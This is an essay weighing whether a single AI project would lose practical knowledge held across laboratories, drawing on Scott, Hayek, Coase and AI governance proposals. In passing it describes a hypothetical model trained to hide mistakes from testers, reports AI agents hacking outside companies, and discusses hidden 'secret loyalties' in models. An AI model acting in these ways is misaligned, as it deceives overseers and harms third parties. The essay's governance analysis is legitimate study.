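# Would a single AI project lose the practical knowledge now spread across laboratories, open-source developers and users?

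## Practical knowledge and the forms a single AI project could take

A handful of companies compete to train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Some writers would replace this competition with a single project, meaning one organisation with a legal or actual monopoly on developing such systems, whether for one country, an alliance or the world. Arguments about the idea are usually about safety, speed and the concentration of power. Its effect on practical knowledge is a less familiar question. Practical knowledge is the skill and judgement people gain by doing something in a particular setting, which written rules only partly capture. Building an AI system, making it safe, learning from its use and catching its abuse all take a good deal of this knowledge. Laboratories, open-source developers, outside testers and ordinary users each hold some of it, and a monopoly would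 change who holds it and who gets to practise it.

In an invented but plausible case, an engineer at one laboratory (an organisation that trains its own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) is monitoring a training run, a computation that occupies thousands of chips for weeks while it adjusts the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Every chart on her screen looks normal, including the loss, which measures the model's error, but she wants to stop and restart from a copy saved the day before. When a colleague asks why, she says vaguely that the curve has been wobbling. A day later the loss shoots up and the run fails. If a government merged her laboratory with four others and she kept her job, would the merged project retain her practical knowledge?

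### Metis, tacit knowledge and knowledge of time and place

In *Seeing Like a State*, a study of why large state schemes fail, the political scientist James Scott calls skills like hers *metis*. He uses the Greek word for the practical skills and acquired intelligence with which people respond to constantly changing surroundings. Metis suits situations that are similar but never exactly the same. It includes rules of thumb, but for Scott its essence is knowing when and how to apply them.

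Scott's clearest illustration is the harbour pilot. The captain of a large freighter can navigate any open sea but hands the ship to a local pilot when approaching a major port, because the pilot knows that harbour's currents, sandbars, unmarked reefs and traffic. Much of this knowledge would be irrelevant in a different port. Scott also applies the word to cycling, boxing, firefighting and diplomacy, so it is too broad to settle questions about AI laboratories until it is divided into narrower kinds of knowledge.

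One part of this practical knowledge, tacit knowledge, has its own literature. Michael Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and later gave the idea its best-known wording in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". He calls knowledge tacit to the extent that the person cannot say what he is relying on. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and keeps his balance through many small muscular acts that he cannot list. Medical diagnosis also depends on tacit knowledge. A textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

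Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. The engineer's remark about the wobbling curve may likewise be sincere but mistaken, and a project that wrote it into its manual could record a false rule in the belief that it had captured her skill.

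Tacit knowledge can be made explicit, though. Scott repeats a story from medical training about a doctor at the start of the twentieth century who was very successful at diagnosing early syphilis but didn't know how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks until the three of them worked out that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes. After that, any doctor could look for the tremor. Scott had the story by hearsay, so it illustrates the process but is weak evidence of how often it succeeds. Codification, the turning of practical knowledge into records, rules, data or software that others can use, may likewise require an expert who is still working and observers with the time to watch.

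Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, described a different kind of knowledge, that of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which he distinguished from scientific knowledge of general rules. His examples are a shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. Such knowledge is easy to put into words, since the agent can say in one sentence which house is free. But it is hard to collect, because thousands of people each hold a different piece, the pieces go out of date, and statistics lose them by grouping together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek used the point against central planning, but his definition does not depend on that argument.

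### The mango tree

Scott also asked what keeps practical knowledge alive, and he drew his answer from a Malaysian village where he did fieldwork. Red ants had infested a mango tree and were ruining most of the fruit before it could ripen. Mat Isa, the elderly head of the household, knew that black ants were enemies of the red ones, and that black ant queens would lay their eggs in the tubes that fallen nipah palm leaves form as they dry. Over several weeks he set out dried fronds, waited until the eggs were beginning to hatch, and propped the fronds against the mango tree. The ants fought for about a week. The black ants took over the ground at the foot of the tree, and since they had no interest in the leaves or fruit, the crop survived.

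Scott infers from this that such knowledge needs, at a minimum, a community of interest, accumulated information and ongoing experimentation. The village had neighbours who cared about the outcome and came to watch, many of them sceptical. Older people remembered that something similar had worked once or twice before, and one man was free to try it again.

A laboratory can meet the same conditions. The engineer has colleagues whose work depends on the run, a shared memory of earlier failures, and a next run on which to test her hunches. A merger might well improve the first two, since she would gain the colleagues and archives of four other laboratories, but it could give her fewer chances to experiment. If one enormous run replaced five large ones, most engineers would watch someone else make the decisions, and newcomers would see fewer failures up close. The project could avoid this loss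 if it chose to use the pooled chips for more runs than before.

Scott is less sentimental about practical knowledge than his examples suggest. He is sure that Mat Isa would have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one, and he sees no reason to mourn the art of making fire with flint once matches are widely available. Similarly, an engineer's feel for failing runs would become dispensable if an instrument could catch them sooner than any engineer could. The amount of practical knowledge a change destroys is therefore a poor measure of the harm unless we also consider what has replaced that knowledge.

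### Dispersed, tacit, bound to a setting, withheld

The knowledge that a single AI project might pool or lose can have at least four properties, which people who argue about such a project often fail to distinguish. Knowledge is dispersed when many people or organisations each hold a different part of it. It is tacit when its holder cannot fully put it into words. It is bound to a setting when it loses most of its value elsewhere, as the pilot's does. It is withheld when its holder could write it down but keeps it secret, usually from rivals. A given piece of knowledge can have any one of these properties without the others.

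A laboratory's data recipe specifies which texts go into training, in what proportions, and after what filtering. Rivals would pay a great deal for it, but it fits in a file, and only the owner's wish to keep it secret stops it from spreading. A merger could therefore release it to all five laboratories in an afternoon.

A research leader's judgement is different. Suppose she can pick the two of ten promising ideas that deserve an expensive test, but can't explain how she does it. Her knowledge is tacit but not dispersed, because only she has it. A monopoly would have that knowledge only while it employed her. Scott's nearest parallel is Red Adair, whose team put out oil-well fires around the world. Before the Gulf War, no other team had much experience of this work, so he could set his own price.

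Other dispersed knowledge is easy to state. A court interpreter notices that a model keeps softening threats when it translates them. A pharmacist notices that it confuses two brand names sold only in her country. Each can report the fault in a sentence and has no motive to hide it, but nobody has all of these observations, and most people who have one do not know that it is worth reporting. Von Hippel, in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to move, and treats tacit information as only a subset of sticky information. He argues that users know much more about their own needs than producers do, and that producers cannot acquire this information economically when it is sticky.

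Knowledge specific to one setting can be useless elsewhere, even when it is fully written down. A data-centre team may keep a log of which racks overheat and which network links drop out under load. The log is open to others in the company and easy to read. If the single project closes that data centre, the log becomes worthless even though it still exists.

These properties can be hard to tell apart from outside, even over many years, as a case from physics shows. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Moscow State University claimed for about twenty years that sapphire crystals had a very high quality factor, a measure of how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. The group reported values of up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere got past about 50 million. Western physicists could not tell whether the Russians had a better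 technique, had better crystals or were wrong. The Russians did nothing to clear this up, and let others suppose that they might have special crystals from military work.

Part of the answer was technique. The Moscow group hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, and Collins says the exact method was too subtle to describe. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week with them, but they still failed to obtain the high value. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work they succeeded. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on American-grown sapphire, with no Russian present.

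Two lessons carry over to AI. First, tacit knowledge can move between organisations, but it moves slowly and through people who work side by side. This counts in favour of a merger, which would have rival engineers work together for years instead of a week. Second, an outsider who sees one laboratory succeed where another fails cannot infer the reason. Collins lists deliberately concealed knowledge among the kinds that a laboratory visit passes on, along with things the expert does not realise the visitor needs to hear and things the expert does right without knowing that they matter. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that Collins counts secrets as tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, and finds the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge ambiguous in their case. It is useful to treat secrets separately here, because a monopoly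 would remove rivalry, the main motive for secrecy between laboratories, but would not by itself help people explain skills they cannot put into words.

The engineer's skill is tacit and partly specific to the code, chips and data of the laboratory where she learned it. If the merged project adopts that laboratory's systems, people from the other four laboratories can learn some of her skill by working beside her. If it adopts a competitor's, she will still have her general engineering skill but won't know the particular systems. How much of her skill would survive the move is an empirical question.

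### Three forms of centralisation

Advocates of a single project have different kinds of organisation in mind. The engineer's case assumes a merger of existing laboratories. A merger would bring over nearly all the staff and every secret file, so it is the most direct way to pool withheld knowledge, a possibility that William MacAskill and the research organisation Forethought have analysed. Its weakness is that the laboratories would have to choose common systems, and knowledge tied to the systems that were dropped would lose its use. Competition law would also have to allow the merger. The industry has already petitioned for an antitrust exemption on safety grounds, a request that the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls dubious.

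Alternatively, a government could contract one company and forbid everyone else to train frontier models. Engineers at the chosen company would keep their data centres, code and working habits. Engineers from the other companies may join it and bring their skills, but their former employers' training recipes would stay secret unless the law forced disclosure, and the rest of those laboratories' knowledge would go unused.

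A state or group of states could also found a new public body. It would begin without a data centre its staff knew well or an archive of failed training runs, and would have to recruit people from organisations that have both. The usual models are the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites.

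Intelsat shows that choosing a single project does not require choosing a single team. Its founding members signed interim agreements in 1964 that disallowed rival regional systems, and an American private company, COMSAT, managed the satellite network for the first fifteen years. COMSAT contracted out the development of the satellites competitively, and the members had free access to all inventions and technical data. The monopoly therefore covered the service, while several firms could keep developing satellites. Forethought does not claim that a multilateral AI project would be desirable, and notes that the stakes are higher for AI than they were for satellites.

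A change of ownership also need not merge the laboratories, since a state could own five of them and leave them as separate as they are now. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies to the general case for central management, and points out that every information technology has eventually prompted the same call. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports milder ideas. These include a larger public role in computing, electricity and data, modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public agency behind much of the American South's hydroelectric power, and "golden shares" that would let governments veto company decisions when public safety is at risk.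 Such a veto would give governments the final say over those decisions but would not move engineers out of their current laboratories.

### Four choices that decide what is at stake

Whatever form a single AI project takes, its founders have to answer four questions, and their answers affect which knowledge survives more than the project's organisational structure does. Here, adapting a model means training it further for a particular use, which costs far less than building it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, study and modify.

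| Choice | Strictest version | Looser version that is still a monopoly | Knowledge most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train frontier models | One team | Several teams or contractors inside the project | Engineers' feel for large runs |
| Who may adapt and sell models | The project alone | Any licensed company | What particular customers need, and where models fail them |
| Whether weights may be open | No open weights for any capable model | Open weights for older or smaller models | What independent developers learn by taking models apart |
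| Whether outsiders may test | Project staff only | Resident evaluators, universities, hired testers | Faults that insiders have stopped noticing |

How a project organises training and how much access it gives outsiders can vary independently. A project could hold a monopoly on training and still license its models to thousands of firms, or it could keep five internal teams and give outsiders no access to any of them. On testing, current policy leans towards more access. According to Townhall, each developer agreed in a recent White House accord to embed third-party evaluators in its laboratories. These evaluators see far more than the public does, but they are few and can examine only what the arrangement allows, so they are a poor substitute for thousands of outside users with unusual uses in mind.

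The training of frontier models is fairly concentrated today. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, puts the number of people now developing the most advanced models at a few thousand. They work for a small number of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the West and a group of Chinese firms, several of which publish open-weight models that trail the best closed ones. A much larger group, of which nobody has a good count, adapts, sells, tests and uses the models. A ban on rival training runs would stop the work of a few thousand specialists, many of whom the project could hire. Closing off adaptation, open weights and outside testing would affect the larger group, which no project could hire and which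 holds most of the knowledge that fits Hayek's description.

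## The argument that a monopoly would destroy knowledge it depends on

Nobody has made this argument in full. Its parts come from writers who were criticizing different things, most of whom were not writing about a single AI project. Combined, the parts make the following argument.

1. Work at the frontier depends on judgement that nobody has written down. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, makes this claim about AI laboratories. The writer gives no other name, but reports having spent a few years on the technical side of one.
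2. Many people and organisations each hold a part of this judgement, and no central body can collect it all. Hayek made the general claim about economies.
3. The judgement stays sound only while people can run independent trials, leave for another employer and prove a consensus wrong. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, argues this from the history of computing.
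4. A monopoly removes the independent trials, the other employers and the rivals. Frey fears that both governments and large companies are pushing AI this way.
5. The monopoly's managers do not notice the loss, because they see only what someone has measured. Scott says this of states and large firms, and jhallard says it of the officials who might come to control AI laboratories.

If all five hold, a single project could be losing the skill it most needs while its reports to ministers showed steady progress.

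### Who should plan

Hayek thought economists had misdescribed what makes an economy hard to run. If one mind knew every resource and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. No mind ever has all that information, so he thought the difficulty was how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. In his view everyone plans, and the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for all or many people should each plan with what they know. He placed monopoly halfway between the two.

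Hayek preferred many planners mainly because circumstances change. A central board could manage well enough if it could leave its plan unchanged for years. But even a large mechanised factory, he observed, keeps running because it can order roof tiles, stationery and many other supplies at short notice, and because another supplier steps in when one fails. A board that gathers all the facts before issuing orders will act too late, so decisions have to stay with what he called the "man on the spot". AI changes about as fast as any industry. According to jhallard, the leading laboratories overtake one another within weeks, sometimes days.

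The man on the spot knows little about events elsewhere, but Hayek argued that he can get the information he needs from prices. If a source of tin disappears, manufacturers all over the world start to use less tin because it costs more. They don't need to know why the price rose, and hardly any of them ever find out.

Hayek made a concession that weakens this argument against an AI monopoly. He accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. Some of what laboratories know is of this kind, such as the general relationship between a model's performance and the computation used to train it. Hayek's argument is about the rest of their knowledge, and he offers no way to estimate how much of it there is in a field like AI.

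### Formulas that only the centre can read

In Hayek's account, the planner fails because he lacks practical knowledge. Scott argues that states and large firms also have a motive for getting rid of it, because the people who hold it are hard to tax, supervise or replace. They therefore keep trying to replace it with standard formulas "legible only from the center". Scott takes an example from the economist Stephen Marglin's work on textiles. Cottage workers set their own pace and controlled the raw material. Factories let owners fix the hours and monitor the material, and Marglin argued that owners could prefer a method that gave them control even when it was less efficient. Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, later wanted managers to gather everything workers knew and reduce it to rules, so that managers could do all the planning.

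Formulas never quite work by themselves. Engineers designed numerically controlled machine tools to work without skilled operators, but left out the small adjustments that operators made for a worn part or a change in temperature. One operator said that all you could do automatically was "produce scrap". In two East German factories before 1989, the employees the plant could least spare held modest posts and did work that didn't appear on the organisation chart. One kept old machinery running by improvisation. The other drove around the country in a Trabant full of soap powder, wine and cosmetics to barter for spare parts.

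Managers can destroy something they depend on in this way. A merger team that relied on the chart to choose cuts at such a factory would have eliminated both posts, and the chart would not have shown the harm. AI laboratories presumably also have people whose value is obvious only to the colleagues who ask them for help.

Even for Soviet collectivisation, one of Scott's worst cases, it is uncertain how long the damage lasts. At a 1989 congress of Soviet agricultural specialists, most of those present wanted to break up the collective farms but despaired at how much skill and initiative farmers had lost over three generations. A woman from Novosibirsk scolded them, asking how they thought rural people had survived sixty years of collectivisation if not by their wits. Scott agrees that collectivisation destroyed many of the skills peasants had before 1930, but he also thinks the survivors became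 good at getting by.

Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, reads Scott's book as the final stage of the long campaign against central planning by the Austrians, Hayek's school of economists. Scott is wary of that reading. He replies, in effect, that markets depend on law, trust and cooperation that they cannot create, and some of his own examples are companies. Chicken firms, for instance, write contracts that dictate the farmer's building, feed and timetable, so that one inspector with a checklist can cover a hundred farms. The argument therefore applies as much to a company that absorbed its rivals as to a government that nationalised them. It also suggests that today's laboratories may be eroding some of their own practical knowledge without state involvement.

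### Zelenograd and Silicon Valley

Under Khrushchev, the Soviet government tried to build its own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. According to Frey, the country had plenty of scientific talent. But Moscow officials directed all the work in Zelenograd, while in California inventors moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once. The Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off.

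Frey thinks central bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at pioneering. Japan illustrates both points. By 1980 its tightly coordinated car industry produced 17 per cent more per worker than the American one, and roughly two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. When software took over from hardware as the leading field in computing, the same coordination crowded out new firms. In the United States, antitrust authorities had forced IBM to sell its software separately from its machines and had broken up AT&T, so no single company could block new firms. If Frey is right, a single AI project would be good at refining known methods of training models but poor at finding new ones.

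Independent trials and the free movement of staff have already produced results in AI. OpenAI bet early on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and jhallard thinks the bet still shows in the company's strength in mathematics and science. Senior staff who disagreed with OpenAI about safety left and founded Anthropic, which looked economically irrational at the time. Under a monopoly, they could only have argued their case inside the project or left the field. Frey worries that non-compete clauses already slow the flow of tacit knowledge between American firms. Californian laboratories can't use them, but a national monopoly would act much like a non-compete clause covering the whole profession.

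The history is suggestive evidence about AI at best. The Soviet Union and California differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of central control. Frey also compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, a more hierarchical technology cluster in New England. Those two regions had more in common, but he gives the comparison only a sentence. His evidence from AI itself is out of date. He argued that scale alone would not bring breakthroughs, noting that large language models scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and later models have since scored far higher on the test's first version. A few very large companies therefore made progress that Frey thought unlikely to come from concentrated scale, but several laboratories were competing throughout, so this does not show that a monopoly would have made the same progress.

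### A laboratory under pressure

Only jhallard applies the argument to work inside an AI laboratory, in response to a public dispute in February 2026. The US Department of War wanted Anthropic to change its terms of service. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing heavy industry, and eventually designated the company a supply-chain risk. In jhallard's view, a laboratory, unlike a steel mill, has no settled formula to hand over. Staff choose the settings for a training run partly by luck, make critical decisions quickly on little evidence, and often cannot explain why a run went well.

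A few researchers can decide whether a laboratory leads or trails, yet hiring them may not be enough. Meta lured top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had still not rejoined the leaders when jhallard wrote. This suggests that some of the skill belongs to teams rather than to individual members. But this is a single case with several possible explanations, and a merger that moved whole teams would avoid this problem.

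The rest of the essay is a thought experiment in which the government compels Anthropic to retrain a model so that it no longer refuses certain military requests. Anthropic complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Nobody goes on strike, but people work late less often, write to one another more formally, and spend time on documents that protect them from blame. Then three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with the alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended and mind the order most.

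Their departure forces research teams to reorganise. New people have to take over fragile systems without the leavers' unwritten knowledge of how everything fits together. jhallard calls this disruption a "reorg tax", and it affects teams that had nothing to do with the government's order. Investors become alarmed. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and regular reports, and security clearances create barriers between colleagues. In the end the government controls a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

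Officials would have trouble seeing this happen. They can observe benchmark rankings, compliance checklists, audit trails and how readily a company agrees to terms, but they can't easily tell how fast a laboratory turns an idea into a model or who is likely to be near the frontier in six months. Once the government is a dominant customer, laboratories have a reason to work on whatever it can see. Frey reports something similar in China, where officials' pursuit of patent counts has filled the registries with low-value filings. jhallard thinks strong commercial demand would limit the distortion, since other customers would still pick the more useful model. A single project that sold its models without competition would not face that check.

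Merging several laboratories differs from coercing an unwilling one, though. In jhallard's story, staff leave partly because others will hire them, and customers leave because a better product exists. A monopoly would remove most of these alternatives, and a state-funded project would not depend on investors' confidence. Staff might also join willingly if they believed in its purpose. But merging five laboratories would be a far larger reorganisation than any in the story, and security clearances would probably separate more people from their colleagues. Staff who could not leave for a rival could still put in less effort, and there would be no competitor whose faster progress showed how much the work had slowed.

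Nationalisation could also be uncontested. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. After such a failure, their teams might break up even without nationalisation, and public ownership could keep them together.

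### Planned organisations that work

Hayek wrote about prices and the allocation of resources, but engineers don't use prices to decide when to restart a training run. Inside a laboratory, managers decide who works on what and which experiments get the chips. A laboratory is already a planned organisation, so a single project might seem to be only a larger one.

The classic statement of this objection is economist Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase observed that a workman moves from one department to another because he is ordered to, not because relative prices have changed. Firms plan because using the market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for every exchange. According to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, he came to the question as a young socialist who had visited Ford and General Motors. He wondered how economists could say Lenin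 was wrong to think the Russian economy could be run like one big factory, when some big American firms ran very well.

Much of the objection is right. A monopoly on frontier training would not plan an economy. It would still buy chips and electricity from other firms, and it could leave decisions to people with local knowledge as readily as a laboratory does now. A reply has to start from Coase's own explanation of why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. As a firm grows, each extra activity may cost more to organise, and managers may use people and equipment less well. He expected both problems to worsen when the activities are dissimilar, far apart or subject to changing prices. He also noted that firms arise voluntarily because they are more efficient, whereas governments impose economic planning on industry.

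Coase said in his 1991 Nobel lecture that a firm can survive only if it coordinates work at a lower cost than either the market or another firm could, and that people find the right mix of planning and markets through competition (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2018).

Coase's account leaves open whether five laboratories are better than one. He thought that inventions such as the telephone tend to make firms larger, so the best number may change with technology. His account suggests finding that number by comparing laboratories of different sizes, which a legal monopoly would prevent. If the project became too large to use its people well, there would be no smaller laboratory doing the same work with fewer people.

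### Guilds and compasses

Scott grants that people often hoard practical knowledge, as guilds, religious fraternities and men in general have done. He thinks much of its disappearance is welcome, as when matches made skill with flint unnecessary. Standard knowledge can open a skill to people whom a guild would have turned away. Older seamen among the Bugis, a seafaring people of Indonesia, remark that "with charts and compasses, anyone can steer". The leading AI laboratories, with their secrets and highly paid experts, look much like guilds, so perhaps people outside them should not regret their loss.

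But the compass was a gain because anyone could have one. A single project might write down everything its engineers knew and keep the result to itself, which would replace several guilds with one larger guild. It also matters who makes the change and why. A seaman uses a compass because it helps him steer, while Taylor's managers collected their workmen's knowledge to take over the planning. Scott objects to planners who claim that their general knowledge is the only kind and have the power to impose it. He says he has no case against simplification as such, which public health and equality before the law both require, and he allows that fixed routines can be exceptionally efficient as long as the task stays repetitive, stable and predictable.

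### A vineyard in the Languedoc

In a review of Scott's book for the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright objected that Scott told stories in which textbook knowledge fails, and opened with one in which it succeeds. In the early 1970s Aimé and Véronique Guibert, a couple with no experience of wine-making, bought a vineyard in the south of France. Received wisdom held that great wine came from a tradition nobody could transfer. Two leading academics told the couple that this was wrong, and that they could match the best of Bordeaux with the right vines, current science and fanatical attention to detail. The Guiberts followed this advice, and one guide called their first declared vintage, the 1978, the Château Lafite of the Languedoc.

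Seabright's more serious complaint is that Scott lists scientific agriculture alongside Soviet collectivisation, as though the two had failed in the same way. Scott's praise of folk medicine also leaves out the large fall in infant mortality, which Seabright attributes almost entirely to modern hygiene and public health displacing traditional practice. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* adds another missing case, Norman Borlaug's Green Revolution, in which the products of Western science transformed farm yields. Seabright agrees that practical knowledge is valuable and needs defending.

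The charge is fair, because a collection of failures cannot show how often central schemes fail. Frey's choice of Zelenograd has the same weakness, since the Soviet state also launched Sputnik. State weapons programmes are another obvious place to look for successes. Scott's cases can still show how practical knowledge is lost, so that others can look for the same process in AI.

The vineyard story supports the argument more than Seabright intended. It counts against the idea that long experience is irreplaceable, but it also shows newcomers independently testing an opinion that most of the trade held. The test could succeed because the Guiberts needed nobody's permission and critics could compare their wine with others. If the established houses of Bordeaux had held a legal monopoly on fine wine, the two professors would have had to persuade those houses, which had the most to lose.

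### What the argument must show about AI

The argument depends on two claims about AI that the examples of vineyards and Soviet factories cannot establish. The first is that the laboratories know different things. If their engineers all have roughly the same skills, a merged project would have many people with each skill and could lose some of them with little harm. The second is that the work is still unsettled. If progress now consists mostly of refining a known method on more chips, both Scott and Frey would expect a centralised project to do rather well.

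The argument also requires that a monopoly could not recreate within itself the diversity it had abolished. Scott's remark that diversity makes even huge organisations more resilient gives some support to the idea that a single project could do this by running several teams. The loss would also have to exceed whatever the laboratories gained by sharing their secrets, and it would have to last, which is doubtful if AI systems take over the researchers' work, as jhallard concedes they may.

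The claim that managers can't see the loss is hard to test, because outsiders can't easily see it either. Someone who insists that the missing skill never shows up in any measurement can't prove that it existed. To make the argument testable, its proponents would have to say what would go wrong and roughly when. After a merger, for instance, engineers might take longer to rescue failing runs, testers might find fewer faults before release, or the project might go years without anyone inside it trying a method its leaders disliked.

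## The argument that one project would pool knowledge that rivalry keeps apart

Supporters of a single project can agree that many organisations hold valuable practical knowledge, but they argue that competition already wastes a lot of it. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory discovers that a routine training step has taught its model to hide mistakes from testers. The laboratory drops the step and tells nobody, because explaining the problem would reveal how it trains its models and admitting it would alarm customers. Four rivals use the same step. Some will spend months finding the fault themselves, and one may release a model without finding it. In a single project, the first team would have had much less reason to keep the fault secret.

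### What rivals keep to themselves

Hard evidence about secrecy is scarce because outsiders can't observe a well-kept secret. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Should there be just one western AGI project* had seen companies share little safety research over the previous year that could be applied to their products. Laboratories had mostly published work without direct applications, such as interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. The commenter doubted that companies would give competitors a working solution to alignment, since it would be valuable intellectual property. This is one observer's impression, but companies clearly have an incentive to withhold such work.

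New companies create more separate stores of knowledge. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 independent AI laboratories founded over two years, with $23 billion in combined funding. Only slightly more than half had published any code. Some are presumably trying things their founders could not try at their old employers, which Frey would count as a gain. But any knowledge they don't publish helps only them.

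Rivalry can also stop a laboratory from acting on what it knows. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that when several companies compete, one that refuses to build a harmful product may leave the profit to another. He counts this as a reason to have one leading company, or very few, though he takes no side overall. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly argued that competition could make it harder for developers to put safety first, and called for more coordination between companies and governments.

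Many of his former colleagues seem to agree. Townhall reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July, over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter about pacing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. A merger would go much further than that. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

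The laboratories have at least discussed merging. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* said one was the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Under this plan, the main laboratories would merge or channel their research through one international consortium. Altman reportedly preferred an international inspectorate.

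### MacAskill's monopoly

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed version, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He proposes a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. The US would have 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions, including the choice of laboratory, would need a two-thirds majority.

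Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would then contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

MacAskill wants the monopoly mainly because it would give its developer "breathing space". He thinks progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems can do AI research, in what he calls an intelligence explosion. A developer with no close rival could pause during that period, and he thinks even pauses of a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. AI systems would by then be able to do safety research, so a month of delay would produce far more of it than a month does today. The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

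His plan would do more to gain time than to pool knowledge. If the project hired only one company, the others would keep their methods to themselves. The project would own the intellectual property in its own work, so several contractors could share later discoveries, but he also wants very strong security. A comment on Forethought's Intelsat study suggests that an AGI project modelled on Intelsat might share only some of its technical information, unlike Intelsat itself, and spread encrypted pieces of a model's weights among its founders. If a single project applied the same caution to daily work, its teams might know as little about each other's mistakes as separate companies do now.

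MacAskill worries about the loss of competence too. He expects an international project to be more bureaucratic than a purely American government one, which could make it fall behind competitors or, through incompetence, lose control of its AI systems. He also expects it to produce less innovation than regulated private companies would, and to carry more danger that someone abuses the concentrated power. He favours the project only tentatively. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, he says he has since grown more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that software-only acceleration would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Either change would make a few months of extra time less valuable.

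### Hadshar and Davidson's balance sheet

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson had reached the opposite conclusion a little over a year earlier, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define a centralised project as the only organisation in the West that does pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model.

The first gain they list is less racing, but they doubt it would be large. Teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and build products that customers can trust, and a monopoly would weaken all of these reasons.

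The other gain comes from combining the West's computing power. This might speed up American development enough to widen the lead over China, and a country with a larger lead can slow down at the dangerous moment with less risk of being overtaken. But Hadshar and Davidson think China might centralise in response. They add that bureaucracy and reduced innovation might take away some of the speed the American project gained from the extra chips.

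In discussing power, Hadshar and Davidson describe the loss that bears most directly on practical knowledge. A single project would leave fewer people with both the technical expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. They are especially worried about "secret loyalties", hidden biases that make a model favour its developers or some small group. Outsiders who have built comparable models would be best placed to find such a bias, but a monopoly would employ most of them. They might keep their skills, but they would no longer be independent of the people they needed to check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses part of this problem by proposing a risk-monitoring team separate from the staff who manage the risks, though outsiders might never hear the team's findings. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, even as vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project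 until Roosevelt died.

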